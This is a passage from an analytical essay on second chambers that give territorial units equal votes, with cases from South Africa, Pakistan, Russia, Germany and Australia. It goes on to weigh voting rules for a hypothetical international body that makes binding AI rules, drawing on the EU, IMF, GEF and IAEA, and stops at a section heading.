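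The 2024 elections made the provinces' equal votes more important. The ANC lost its majority in the National Assembly, falling to 159 seats, but kept outright majorities in five provincial legislatures. These five provinces have only about 41 per cent of the population, yet together they can defeat a provincial bill, and the other parties' 241 Assembly seats are too few to override them. The ANC could therefore permanently block such a bill in the equal-unit chamber, which it could not do if the provinces' votes were weighted by population.

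### Pakistan: strong on the constitution, weak on ordinary law

Punjab has 53 per cent of Pakistan's people but the same 23 senators as Balochistan, which has 6 per cent. Equal representation protects the smaller provinces less than it appears to on ordinary bills, because a joint sitting can settle disagreements between the houses by majority vote, and senators make up less than a quarter of its members.

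In November 2021 Pakistan's government used a joint sitting to pass, by 221 votes to 203, an election bill that had stalled in the Senate, where the opposition had more seats. Senators voted in the joint sitting, but the Senate could no longer block the bill on its own. On money bills, the Senate can only make recommendations.

Constitutional amendments need two-thirds of each house, which in the Senate means 64 of the 96 senators. An amendment that reorganised the higher courts and the military command passed in November 2025 with exactly 64 votes, so losing any one of them would have defeated it. Two of those votes came from senators whose parties opposed the amendment.

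Combined with equal Senate seats, the two-thirds rule protects Punjab in the National Assembly and the other provinces in the Senate. Punjab has just over half the seats in the Assembly, enough to block an amendment there. Its senators could also block one alone if Senate seats followed population, but with equal seats they are too few. Senators from any two of the other provinces can block an amendment in the Senate if they vote together.

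### Russia: the same seats with different members

A second chamber can change a great deal while representation stays equal, as Russia's did. In the late 1990s each region's two seats in the Federation Council belonged to its governor and the head of its legislature. Many governors had won elections and had local power bases. In 1999 the council refused three times to approve President Boris Yeltsin's dismissal of the prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov.

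A reform under Vladimir Putin in 2000 replaced these leaders with full-time representatives. Each region's governor now chooses one and its legislature the other, and the president can appoint up to 30 more members. As the Kremlin tightened its control over governors and regional legislatures, the members they chose lost most of their independence. On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council voted unanimously to let Putin use troops abroad.

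The council's formal powers over legislation would limit it even if its members were more independent. The State Duma, the first chamber, can override it on ordinary laws with 300 of its 450 votes, and most bills count as approved if the council does not consider them within 14 days. But in both 1999 and 2022 the council's approval was required, and the Duma could not override it. Each region had two seats on both occasions. The 2022 vote was unanimous, so weighting votes by population would not have changed the result.

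## Effects on governments, and why some strong chambers are abolished

A second chamber can affect who governs as well as which bills pass. In most parliamentary systems only the first chamber can dismiss the government, so a coalition can take office with a majority there alone. But if the second chamber can block the coalition's bills, parties have a reason to seek a majority in both houses from the start. Lijphart expected in 1984 that they would form oversized cabinets to get one, including more parties than a first-chamber majority needs.

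A government that adds a coalition partner to win a majority in the second chamber has to share power with it. Suppose parties A and B hold 55 of the 100 seats in the first chamber but only 46 of 100 in the second, and party C has eight in each. Bringing C into government would give the coalition 54 seats in the second chamber, but C would expect ministries and a say over every bill, including those it would have supported anyway. A and B may prefer to govern without C and look for the missing votes one bill at a time.

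### Evidence from the formation of governments

Druckman, Martin and Thies (2005), in *Influence Without Confidence*, tested whether parties consider the second chamber when they form governments. Each time parties bargained over a new government, the researchers treated every possible combination of the parties in parliament as a potential government, so a parliament with seven parties had 127. They then estimated what made a combination more likely to take office. Combinations with a majority in both chambers were more likely to do so, which suggested that a second chamber could influence the choice of government without any power to dismiss it.

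In *Do (weak) upper houses matter for cabinet formation?*, Eppner and Ganghof (2015) reproduced this result but found that two countries with weak second chambers accounted for the whole effect. The original study had miscoded one of them, Ireland. The result was also suspicious because parties should care least about controlling a chamber that can do little to stop them.

Eppner and Ganghof later found better evidence by looking at institutions with real vetoes. *Institutional veto players and cabinet formation* (2017) covered 21 parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies from 1955 to 2012. Semi-presidential democracies have both an elected president and a prime minister who needs parliament's confidence. Potential governments were more likely to take office if they controlled the institution that held the veto.

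The effect was larger in countries that later abolished the veto. Eppner and Ganghof suggested that some vetoes put more pressure on parties than others, giving parties more reason both to control those vetoes and to abolish them. But a reform decades later is a poor measure of that pressure, and they next looked for its sources in the rules.

### Coalition talks and the timing of bills

A second chamber may also prolong coalition talks by giving the parties more to consider, but studies that control for other differences between countries disagree about whether it does. Giannetti and colleagues examined 275 government formations in their twelve European countries with two chambers. Talks lasted 35 days on average, compared with 20 days in 15 countries with one chamber. This difference is weak evidence of the second chamber's effect, because averages varied widely between countries, from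 86 days in the Netherlands to six in France and one in Sweden.

The more surprising result concerns party make-up. Where the second chamber had strong powers, talks were shorter when its party make-up differed more from that of the first. One possible reason is that a different second chamber rules out some coalitions. In an example from the study, the parties have these shares of the seats:

| Party | First chamber | Second chamber |
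|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 26% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 19% | 19% |
| E | 0% | 10% |

Leaving aside a coalition of all four parties, seven coalitions have a majority in the first chamber. Two of them, A with C and A with D, do not have a majority in the second, so parties that want to control both chambers have five coalitions to choose from.

Parties may also bargain less because they expect less from the agreement. If the second chamber is likely to block much of a government's programme, they have little reason to spend weeks on the details. Elections that renew part of the second chamber during the government's term have a similar effect, because they may soon change the chamber's majority.

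The researchers measured the difference between the chambers by adding up the gaps between each party's two shares and halving the total, which gives 10 in the example. Where the second chamber's legislative powers equalled those of the first, each additional point raised the chance of a deal on any given day by 3.4 per cent, compounding to about 40 per cent for ten points. In countries with weak second chambers, the difference had no clear effect. The study doesn't show whether parties agreed sooner because they had fewer options or because they put less into the agreement, and these explanations have very different implications for how well the government will work.

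A government can adapt to the second chamber by choosing when to push its bills. Germany's 16 states hold elections on different dates, and one election can change the majority in the Bundesrat. Garwe, Engst and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Strategies*, tested whether the federal government hurries its bills when it may soon lose its majority there and delays them when it may soon gain one. They examined 1,966 bills that the government or its parties introduced between 1998 and 2013, and checked whether any state election in the following 90 days could change the majority.

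On 31 March 2010, for example, the governing parties held 37 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, two more than they needed for a majority. Six of the 37 came from North Rhine-Westphalia, which was due to hold a state election on 9 May. A bill introduced on 31 March might therefore reach the Bundesrat after the government had lost its majority there.

The table below shows how many days a bill could be expected to take in the Bundestag, after allowing for differences such as policy area and parliamentary term.

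| Type of bill | Government may lose its Bundesrat majority | No change possible | Government may gain a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the Bundesrat's consent | 49 | 73 | 109 |
| Bundestag can override the Bundesrat | 73 | 85 | 100 |

As the researchers predicted, the effect was larger where the Bundesrat had an absolute veto. Only 71 bills faced a possible loss of the majority and 49 a possible gain, so the results depend on a small part of the data. The government may also have chosen simpler bills when time was short, instead of moving the same bills through faster. Either way, the results are evidence that a government's patience, which is fixed in the bargaining model, depends partly on the electoral calendar.

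### Veto power and restrictiveness

Ganghof and Eppner (2016) argued in *Equilibrium Veto Players* that institutions with the same veto over laws can constrain governments to very different degrees. They used the term "restrictiveness" for how far an institution limits parties' choices when they form governments and pass laws, apart from how final its veto is.

They compared eight institutions that had an absolute or nearly absolute veto over ordinary laws for at least part of the period from 1955 to 2015. Seven were second chambers. The other was a rule in Finland's single-chamber parliament that let one-third of the members postpone a bill until after the next election. An institution gets a point for each of these features:

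- **Supermajority.** Passing a bill takes more than a simple majority. The members whose votes decide the matter are then further from the political centre than the median members of two separate chambers need be.
- **Similar electoral systems.** The two houses use the same type of electoral system. Australia avoids this point because its lower house tends to produce a one-party government near the centre, while proportional representation in the Senate gives that government several possible partners.
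- **Party discipline.** Parties can control how their members vote. In the Bundesrat each state must cast all its votes the same way, which makes this impossible when rival parties govern a state together.
- **No useful dissolution.** The government cannot threaten the institution with an early election. The Dutch Senate gets this point even though dissolution is legally possible, because the same provincial councils would elect the new one.
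- **Power of dismissal.** The second chamber can take part in removing the government.
- **Stable membership.** The party balance changes little between elections to the first chamber. In the Bundesrat it changed 4.4 times per Bundestag term on average.

| Country | Super-majority | Similar electoral systems | Party discipline | No useful dissolution | Power of dismissal | Stable membership | Score |
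|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Sweden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Scores could run from 0 to 6, but only two values occur, so the index divides the cases into two permissive ones and six restrictive ones. The equal weights are hard to defend. Italy's Senate can bring down a government on its own, while Japan's second chamber gets the same score partly because nobody can dissolve it. Sweden gets the point for dismissal although its two houses voted on confidence together, so its second chamber had no separate power to remove a government.

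Ganghof and Eppner then repeated the analysis of government formation with 430 cases. In the restrictive group, controlling the institution with the veto made a potential government about 2.5 times as likely to take office. The figure fell to 1.8 when they also allowed for pre-election pacts between parties and the advantages of parties already in government. In the permissive pair, Australia and Germany, control made no detectable difference. But the estimate for that pair was so imprecise that, after the two adjustments, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

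*Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Ganghof 2021) reports a larger test in a chapter written with Eppner. The test adds the Australian states, whose governments also depend on parliament, and covers 369 government formations in 28 political systems between 1975 and 2018. A revised index adds a point if a new government needs a vote of approval in the second chamber, and deducts points for features that make governing easier. Where the index was highest, control of the second chamber multiplied a potential government's odds of taking office by about 4.5. With more permissive designs, the researchers found no measurable effect.

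Only Italy and pre-reform Belgium have the top score on that scale. In both countries the second chamber could dismiss the government, so parties understandably wanted a majority there. They rarely had to make a special effort to get one, since about 95 per cent of possible first-chamber majorities also had a majority in the second chamber. The 4.5 therefore mostly reflects the power to dismiss a government and is weak evidence that a veto over laws alone changes who governs.

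### Why some chambers were abolished and others survived

A restrictive second chamber does little harm to a government if both houses have the same majority, because its veto then adds no constraint beyond the first chamber's. A permissive second chamber can leave the government room to find votes even when its majority is different. Ganghof and Eppner expected pressure for reform to be greatest when a chamber was restrictive and had a different majority. They measured how well the majorities matched by checking whether each potential government had a majority in both houses or in neither.

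| Country | Restrictiveness | Potential governments with the same status in both | Major reform by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 71% | None |
| Australia | 2 | 76% | None |
| Finland | 4 | 75% | Minority veto abolished in 1987 |
| Japan | 4 | 90% | None |
| Sweden | 4 | 91% | Second chamber abolished in 1970 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 93% | None |
| Italy | 4 | 96% | None |
| Belgium | 4 | 97% | Absolute veto removed in 1995 |

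Finland fits the prediction best. It had one chamber, so the comparison is between an ordinary majority and the two-thirds needed to overcome the minority veto. The constitution included the veto to protect against socialist governments, but the left later used it to defend the welfare state against the right. Once both sides had experienced the veto's disadvantages, they agreed to abolish it, although the constitution was fairly hard to amend.

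The Social Democrats were persistently over-represented in Sweden's second chamber, which affected who could form a government. Sweden's average score of 91 per cent does not show this advantage, so it seems too high for the theory. The non-socialist parties wanted a single chamber so that they would have a chance to replace the Social Democrats in office. The Social Democrats resisted until they suffered electoral setbacks, then accepted the change as part of a deal that included a new electoral system for the lower house. They expected the new system to keep their opponents divided.

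Belgium does not fit this pattern. Its two houses had almost identical majorities, and the Senate lost power because the country was becoming a federation. Ganghof and Eppner suggest that politicians expected the language groups to make the new Senate differ more from the lower house, so they weakened it in advance. They call this explanation somewhat speculative.

Eight cases are too few to show that restrictiveness leads to abolition. A random choice of three of the eight for reform would leave out both Australia and Germany 36 per cent of the time. Both countries are also federations with constitutions that are hard to amend, which alone could explain why their second chambers survived. The researchers already knew which institutions had survived when they chose the six features.

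The count also depends on what qualifies as a major reform. Germany changed its constitution in 2006 to reduce the number of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent, and their share fell from an average of about 55 per cent to 39 per cent. Ganghof regards this as a partial return to the original plan, because the constitution's drafters had expected a share of no more than 10 per cent. The reform still reduced the veto power of one of the two chambers that the theory predicts should be safe.

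For Italy, the theory came closer to making a prediction, and it was right about the pressure for reform, although the reform failed. In 2016 the Italian Senate was restrictive, and the two houses' majorities had been diverging since the early 1990s. The government proposed a smaller, indirectly elected Senate with only a delaying veto over ordinary laws. Both houses accepted the plan, but voters rejected it in a referendum. Ganghof attributes the defeat partly to the plan's connection to a new electoral law, which would have guaranteed an absolute majority of lower-house seats to a list with 40 per cent of the vote.

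#### Victoria and Western Australia

The Australian states provide a better comparison because their political systems are so similar. Until the 1980s, Victoria and Western Australia had restrictive second chambers that could refuse the government money and were elected under the same system as the first chambers. The second chamber tended to approve whatever it received when one party controlled both houses, but clashed sharply with the government when the opposition controlled it. In Western Australia, extra weight for rural votes also guaranteed the conservative parties a majority in the second chamber.

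Labor governments in the two states reformed these chambers instead of abolishing them. In Western Australia, Labor mainly wanted to end the extra weight for rural votes in both houses. The National Party, which held the balance of power, would agree only to proportional representation in the second chamber. Proportional representation made it easier for a government to find partners in the chamber, which kept its full veto, even over the budget.

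Victoria went further, in two stages. A 1984 reform fixed the first three years of each parliamentary term, so the second chamber could no longer force an election then by refusing the government money. In 2002 Labor, which had tried many times to abolish the second chamber, won a majority in both houses and had the votes to do so, but chose to keep it. The 2003 reform introduced proportional representation, ended the chamber's veto over the budget and allowed the government to call an early election for both houses if the houses could not agree on a bill. A joint sitting can settle such disputes after an election.

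New South Wales, South Australia and Tasmania already had permissive second chambers, and none lost its veto over laws in the period studied. The comparison supports Ganghof's argument that a country can reduce conflict by making a second chamber less restrictive, without removing its veto. But politics also shaped these reforms, since Labor had particular reasons to object to chambers that conservatives had long controlled, and its success depended on how many votes it had.

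### Two chambers, one of which can dismiss the government

Lijphart argued in 1984 that a government that answers to parliament fits badly with a strong second chamber, because rival majorities can each claim a mandate from the voters. In 2019 a Dutch state commission advised against directly electing the Senate because it feared that two election results could produce a deadlock that would be hard to resolve in a parliamentary system.

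Ganghof's answer is to separate the power to reject laws from the power to remove a government. In what he calls semi-parliamentary government, voters elect two chambers that must both agree to laws, but only one chooses and dismisses the prime minister. Ganghof, Eppner and Pörschke (2018), in *Australian bicameralism as semi-parliamentarism*, describe this as the mirror image of semi-presidential government, in which the executive has two parts and only one needs parliament's support to stay in office. In a semi-parliamentary system, parliament is the branch with two parts, and the government needs the support of only one of them to stay in office.

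The two chambers can then use different electoral systems. A majoritarian system in the first gives voters a clear choice of government, while proportional representation in the second reflects their views more exactly. Suppose one party governs with a majority in the first chamber but holds only 17 of the 40 seats in the second. The main opposition has 14, a left-wing party five and a rural party four. The government needs 21 votes to pass a bill. It can pass an environmental bill with the left-wing party and a farm bill with the rural party, or turn to the main opposition if both ask for too much. If the left-wing party were in the cabinet instead, that party could hold up every bill.

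A government without a majority in the second chamber can find support bill by bill only if the opposition has no majority there either. Ganghof cites research on Japan which found that governments could often do this when they merely lacked a majority. When the main opposition controlled the chamber, as in 2007–9, far less legislation passed. Proportional representation makes such control less likely but does not rule it out.

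Ganghof prefers this arrangement to a presidential system, which also separates the government from part of the legislature but gives executive power to one person whom parliament cannot remove for political reasons. However, the evidence is mostly Australian, because the seven existing systems he classifies as semi-parliamentary are Australia's federal system, five of its states, and Japan. Nobody designed any of them with this model in mind.

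Giving each territorial unit the same number of seats counts against a chamber in this scheme. Ganghof and colleagues say that voters should be equally represented in both houses, and they list unequal vote weights among the ways Australia's federal system departs from the ideal. New South Wales comes closest to that ideal. A chamber with equal seats for each unit could still have the other features, but its majority would have a weaker claim to speak for voters as a whole when it rejected a bill.

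*Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges* (2024) proposes applying part of the model to presidential and semi-presidential countries. The chapter argues that two equally powerful chambers with different voting systems would make it harder for one party to control the whole state, and could reduce the damage from polarised or fragmented party systems. Most democracies are not parliamentary and seldom change their form of government, so reforming the chambers may be more realistic than removing the president.

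The United States and Argentina already combine a president with two powerful chambers, so the main change for them would be the emphasis on different voting systems. The benefits are less certain than in a parliamentary country. A president who can veto bills adds another set of preferences, and the president and the two chambers may agree on very little. The president would also stay in office throughout a deadlock, whereas in Australia or Japan the first chamber can replace the government.

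### The power to refuse money

If a second chamber can refuse to fund the state, it may be impossible to give it power over laws without also giving it power over the government's survival. A government that cannot pay its employees will have to resign or call an election, whatever the constitution says about confidence. When Australia's Senate held up the budget in 1975, the governor-general and the chief justice argued that the government had to answer to both houses because the Senate could deny it money.

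Ganghof replies that many experts no longer think Australia's Senate could use its power in this way. The Senate still has the power, so this is a judgement about how politicians would behave. His better argument is that a second chamber does not need this power. In New South Wales the second chamber has no absolute veto over the budget, but it can reject other laws. Victoria's second chamber has also remained influential since 2003, because a premier will seldom want to call an early election over one bill, and the next regular election can be years away.

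A rule that protects only the budget would still leave a hostile majority in the second chamber with other ways to put pressure on a government, as Japan shows. Japan's second chamber has no final veto over the budget, but it can reject bills that the government needs to put the budget into effect. In 1998 it also forced the head of the Defence Agency to resign by passing a formally non-binding censure motion and refusing to take part in debates. Some scholars conclude that a Japanese government depends on both houses in practice.

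Taking away all of a second chamber's power over money also has a drawback, because its members often care most about taxes and spending. One possible compromise is Switzerland's rule that the lower figure applies when the houses disagree on a budget item, which lets either house refuse an increase while the rest of the budget takes effect. A parliamentary country could adopt a similar rule, but it would need a minimum, such as the previous year's spending, because a second chamber could otherwise make it impossible to govern by voting for very low figures across the whole budget.

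## Which arrangement a global AI body could copy

Suppose governments create an international body that can make binding rules on advanced AI, such as rules on safety tests, data centre inspections and access to the most capable models. Small states will want an equal vote because the rules will bind them too. Large states, and the states that host the leading developers, will not want small states to outvote them. The body therefore needs a chamber where each state has an equal vote and which can change decisions, without letting states with a small share of the world's population rule or block everything.

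The UN has 193 members, so if each has one vote, any 97 of them form a majority. The 97 least populous members, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, have about 285 million people, according to the UN-based projections for 2026 in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100*. That is 3.4 per cent of the world total of 8.3 billion given in *All countries*, a table from INED, France's institute for demographic studies. Voting by population would shift control to a handful of large states, since India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have 51 per cent of the world's people.

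Requiring more than a simple majority of states makes it harder for small states to pass a measure but easier for them to block one. The table below gives the smallest share of the world's people that could pass or block a measure in a chamber where each of the 193 states has one vote.

| States needed to pass a measure | Smallest share of people that could pass it | States needed to block it | Smallest share of people that could block it |
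|---|---|---|---|
| 97 (simple majority) | 3.4% | 97 | 3.4% |
| 107 (55 per cent) | 4.7% | 87 | 2.4% |
| 116 (60 per cent) | 6.0% | 78 | 1.7% |
| 129 (two-thirds) | 8.8% | 65 | 0.9% |

A second requirement, based on population, would stop the smallest states from passing measures alone, but they could still block them. To make blocking harder, the body would have to lower the number of states needed to pass a measure. If 65 states were enough to pass a measure, it would take 129 to block one, but the 129 smallest have under 9 per cent of the world's people.

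These are worst cases because the 97 smallest members include Norway, Belarus, Singapore and Nicaragua, which are unlikely to vote together on AI or most other issues.

### Double majorities in use

The best-known double majority is in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote on laws. Most proposals from the European Commission, the EU's executive, need the support of at least 55 per cent of the states (15) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population between them.

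Any 13 states can therefore block a proposal. By Visic's figures, the 13 smallest have about 10 per cent of the EU's people, while under the same requirement in the UN, states with 2.4 per cent of the members' total population could block one. The EU rule would be much less balanced at world scale because populations differ far more between UN members than between EU members.

States with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can also block a measure, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have 47 per cent and still need a fourth state. A global body could add the reverse safeguard, so that a group of small states could block a measure only if it also had, say, 10 per cent of the world's population. The 87 smallest states would then need the support of India or China, or of a pair such as the United States and Indonesia.

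India and China have 34.8 per cent of the world's people, so a 65 per cent population requirement would leave them just short of a joint veto. Whether they had one could depend on whether the total included territories outside the UN. The United States has only 4.2 per cent, and neither the population requirement nor the required number of states in the EU rule would give it much protection.

#### Weighting by money

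The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects, mostly in developing countries, gives states weight according to how much they have paid. Its founding document, set out in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), creates a Council of 32 members, each representing a single state or a group of states. Sixteen come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

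The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise any member can demand a formal vote. To pass, a proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating states, and its supporters must account for 60 per cent of all contributions. A member who represents several states can cast their votes separately. Contributions count cumulatively, so long-standing donors keep the weight they have built up and new donors gain weight slowly.

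The Council's rules of procedure, which GEF (2024) reprinted with amendments, normally allow a formal vote only at the meeting after the motion is circulated. Regular meetings usually take place in June and December, so a vote can take six months unless the Council holds a special meeting. The chief executive can also ask members to approve an urgent decision between meetings, but any member can delay it until the next meeting by objecting. These delays probably do little harm to a fund for multi-year projects, but a rule for an AI model due out in August would be of little use if it were adopted in December.

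The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets a higher bar for changes to its founding treaty. Under the IMF's Articles of Agreement, three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the total votes, must accept an amendment. Votes depend mainly on each member's quota, its financial share in the Fund. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement* set the same requirement for the World Bank's main lending arm. The United States held 16.05 per cent of that arm's votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page, so it could block an amendment alone.

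Small members might seem irrelevant under such a rule, but the count of members has mattered at least once. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* gives the dates on which members accepted two amendments proposed in 2008, each of which needed 113 members:

- **Voting power.** An amendment that increased the voice of poorer members had 113 acceptances by 27 January 2011. It reached 85 per cent of the votes only on 28 February, when the Czech Republic accepted.
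- **Investment.** An amendment that widened the Fund's power to invest had more than 85 per cent of the votes by 24 January 2011, but only 109 members. It still needed Samoa, St Kitts and Nevis, Tonga and Gabon, which together had 0.13 per cent of the votes. Gabon, the last of them, accepted on 16 February.

The wait for the four small members lasted about three weeks and may have been purely administrative, so it is weak evidence that they had bargaining power. A large member can cause a much longer delay. The IMF's governors approved reforms in December 2010, but the US Congress did not agree to them until December 2015.

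A very high threshold has drawbacks even for the state that gains a veto. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Dennis Leech's finding that the 85 per cent rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Leech also found that American voting power, measured by an index, falls steeply as the required majority rises. The United States can block any measure that needs 85 per cent, but so can many combinations of other members, which makes it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals.

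### Whether the Council or the Parliament wins

The EU Council shares power over most laws with the European Parliament, which voters elect directly and whose seats are loosely proportional to each country's population. Together they are the closest existing model for a two-chamber international legislature. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called co-decision, the Commission proposes a law and both chambers must approve the same text. If they disagree after two readings each, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from both tries to write a joint text. The proposal fails if the committee cannot agree or if either chamber rejects the joint text.

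The procedure was less equal when it began in 1993. If conciliation failed, the Council could adopt its own text unless an absolute majority in the Parliament rejected it. The Parliament complained that this was not genuine co-decision, and a treaty change that took effect in 1999 removed the Council's right to act alone.

Researchers disagree about whether the Parliament or the Council has done better since then. Costello and Thomson (2013) compared what each wanted with the outcomes of many proposals negotiated between 1999 and 2009. They found that the Parliament did better than under the older consultation procedure, in which it could only give an opinion, but still less well than the Council because the Council kept some bargaining advantages.

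Koenig, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) studied only conciliation between 1999 and 2002, and found that the Parliament won most conflicts. The Council was more successful when a conflict had several dimensions. Both studies could be right, because conciliation deals only with disputes that are still unsettled after two readings. If the Parliament gives way early when its position is weak, it is more likely to win the disputes that remain.

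The voting rules give the Council one of its advantages. At first reading the Parliament can amend a proposal by a majority of the votes cast, but at second reading it needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720 however many attend. A text the Council returns can therefore survive even if most of those voting want to change it, because too few members are present.

The Council's higher threshold for its own decisions may also help it, because a difference in thresholds can create a bias. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, modelled conciliation as strategic bargaining and predicted strongly biased outcomes.

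Suppose current policy is at 0, and both houses have members whose preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The Parliament decides by simple majority, so its median member, at 50, is decisive. If the Council needs 65 per cent of its votes, its decisive member is at 35, because the 65 per cent who want at least that much change must all agree. Suppose the two bargain until each has moved the same distance towards the policy it wants. They settle at 35, where both have gained 35 points. The Council gets the policy it wants, while the Parliament falls 15 points short.

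A demanding threshold thus helps a chamber that wants less change than the other and hinders one that wants more. If small states want strict rules on AI and large states do not, requiring a two-thirds vote in the equal-unit chamber would make it harder for the small states to pass those rules.

#### The AI Act

Both houses made gains in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which ended in a deal in December 2023. The Parliament wanted to ban police from using live facial recognition in public places, while the Council wanted exceptions. The final law forbids this use except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims and preventing terrorist attacks, which is closer to the Council's position.

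The Parliament did better on general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany built such models. The Act still includes binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models. The three governments represented more than enough of the EU's population to block the Act, but they needed a fourth state to join them. All 27 governments approved the deal in February 2024.

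The law shows that states hosting developers may accept rules they first opposed when they cannot easily block them, though one law is too little evidence to tell which house is stronger in general. It is also weak evidence about how states would behave in a global body. A country that left the EU over one law would lose its whole place in the single market, while a country that left a body dealing only with AI would probably lose much less.

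### What recent AI proposals say about voting

The UN's new AI bodies cannot make binding rules, so they have not had to decide how states should vote on them. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence rather than set policy. China's July 2025 announcement proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization did not specify a voting rule either.

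The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, voted against. The Assembly could appoint the panel over American objections, but it could not make the United States cooperate with it.

### Four arrangements compared

A designer could give the equal-unit chamber the same powers as the first chamber on all matters, the same powers on some matters and only a power to delay on the rest, or only a power to delay. The fourth option is a single body that decides by double majority. The table sets out the version of each option that seems most workable, assuming that votes in the first chamber follow population where there are two chambers.

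| | Equal powers on everything | Equal powers on listed matters, delay elsewhere | One body with a double majority | Delay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes** | Either chamber | Either chamber on listed matters, a secretariat on others | A secretariat or any sizeable group of states | A secretariat or the first chamber |
| **Votes needed from equal states** | Simple majority | Simple majority | About 55 per cent, with a population minimum for blocking | Simple majority to delay |
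| **Members** | Chosen separately for each chamber | Chosen separately for each chamber | Government delegates | Government delegates or independent members |
| **Control of the executive** | First chamber can dismiss it | First chamber can dismiss it, both confirm its head | The whole body, with dismissal only for cause | First chamber can dismiss it |
| **Would host states stay?** | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, depending on the weights | Most likely |

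#### Equal powers on everything

Full equality between the chambers gives small states the strongest bargaining position. Large states would have to negotiate over every rule, and small states could ask for access to models or help with safety testing in return for their agreement. Two equal chambers can settle most of their disputes even when their majorities differ, as the Swiss councils do.

But Switzerland's chambers belong to one country with shared parties, and none of its cantons can leave when it loses a vote. In a global body, states with 3.4 per cent of the world's population could hold up the budget or the response to a dangerous model. A rich government might also win their support cheaply, for example by giving free computing time to a country of 12,000 people, whose vote in the equal-unit chamber would count as much as India's.

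The veto would also help small states less than it appears to, because it preserves existing policy. Where no binding AI rules exist, states that want such rules gain nothing from the right to reject proposals, unless they can trade it for something else. They need the right to propose a rule and force the other chamber to vote on it. This fits the evidence on spending, where small states' gains depended heavily on who wrote the proposals.

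States hosting the leading AI developers would have the least reason to join. The United States would have one of 193 votes in the chamber of states and about 4 per cent of the votes in the population chamber. China would have 17 per cent in the population chamber, but a majority of small states could still outvote it in the chamber of states.

#### Equal powers on listed matters

The second arrangement gives the equal-unit chamber an absolute veto only over decisions where equality between states is most justified. These could include amending the treaty, admitting and expelling members, setting national contributions, and sharing the benefits of AI. The chamber could only delay decisions on safety standards, inspections and other technical matters.

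International bodies already vary their thresholds by subject. The IMF requires 70 per cent of the votes to choose how to value special drawing rights, a reserve asset it creates, and 85 per cent to issue more of them. Suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 per cent, while expelling the member takes a majority of the governors holding 85 per cent of the votes. Varying thresholds in this way lets small states defend their basic interests without giving them a veto over routine decisions.

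The boundary would cause disputes. A test that every new model must pass is a technical standard, but it also determines which countries can use the model and who pays for the testing. Peru's senators and deputies have fought over what counts as a separate matter. The list could also grow, as it did in Germany, where the consent requirement came to cover several times as many laws as the constitution's drafters had expected. An independent panel could classify each measure within a few days, and additions to the list could require the agreement of both chambers.

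If both chambers could dismiss the head of the inspectorate, the equal-unit chamber could use that power to win concessions on matters it was only supposed to be able to delay. Giving only one chamber the power of dismissal makes the other less of a constraint. The EU has a similar arrangement, in which the Parliament can force out the whole Commission but the Council cannot. Both chambers could still confirm the appointment, so that small states could reject a candidate they did not trust.

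This arrangement seems the best of the four for a body with real powers, provided that small states can also propose measures on the listed matters. Without that right, they could protect what they already have but would struggle to gain a share of the benefits from AI. A serious weakness is that host states would still have to accept losing votes on some technical rules.

#### One body with a double majority

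A single body voting by double majority would be simpler and could act faster, because rules would not need a second debate or pass back and forth between two chambers. Neither a majority of small states nor a few populous ones could pass a rule alone. Governments already know the method from the EU and the GEF.

Two chambers add little if the same governments instruct the members of both. Each government would vote the same way twice, once with equal weight and once weighted by population, so the same final texts would pass as in a single chamber that required a double majority. A second chamber is worth adding only if its members come from elsewhere, such as national parliaments, or if it can write its own proposals and force negotiations.

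A double majority mainly lets small states block decisions, and only if enough of them act together. Much can also depend on who prepares the decisions. In the GEF, the secretariat determines the content of the joint work programme, which the Council then approves. The chief executive, who heads the secretariat, serves four years and can be reappointed once, and the Council can remove the chief executive only for cause. In an AI body, the equivalent official would decide which safety standards reached a vote unless groups of states could also make proposals.

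The choice of the second weight matters even more. Weighting votes by population would give the United States little influence, while weighting them by contributions would give rich countries more influence than poor ones. Weighting them by computing power would favour the few states that most need to be restrained, and if the voting threshold were as high as the IMF's, one of them could block any decision. Adding a third weight would protect more interests, but each added condition makes another veto possible.

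Reserved seats would be a less drastic way to include the host states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reserves seats on its 35-member board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Every member state has one vote in the agency's General Conference. A reserved seat gives an advanced country early information and a say in proposals without letting it veto decisions alone.

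#### Delay only

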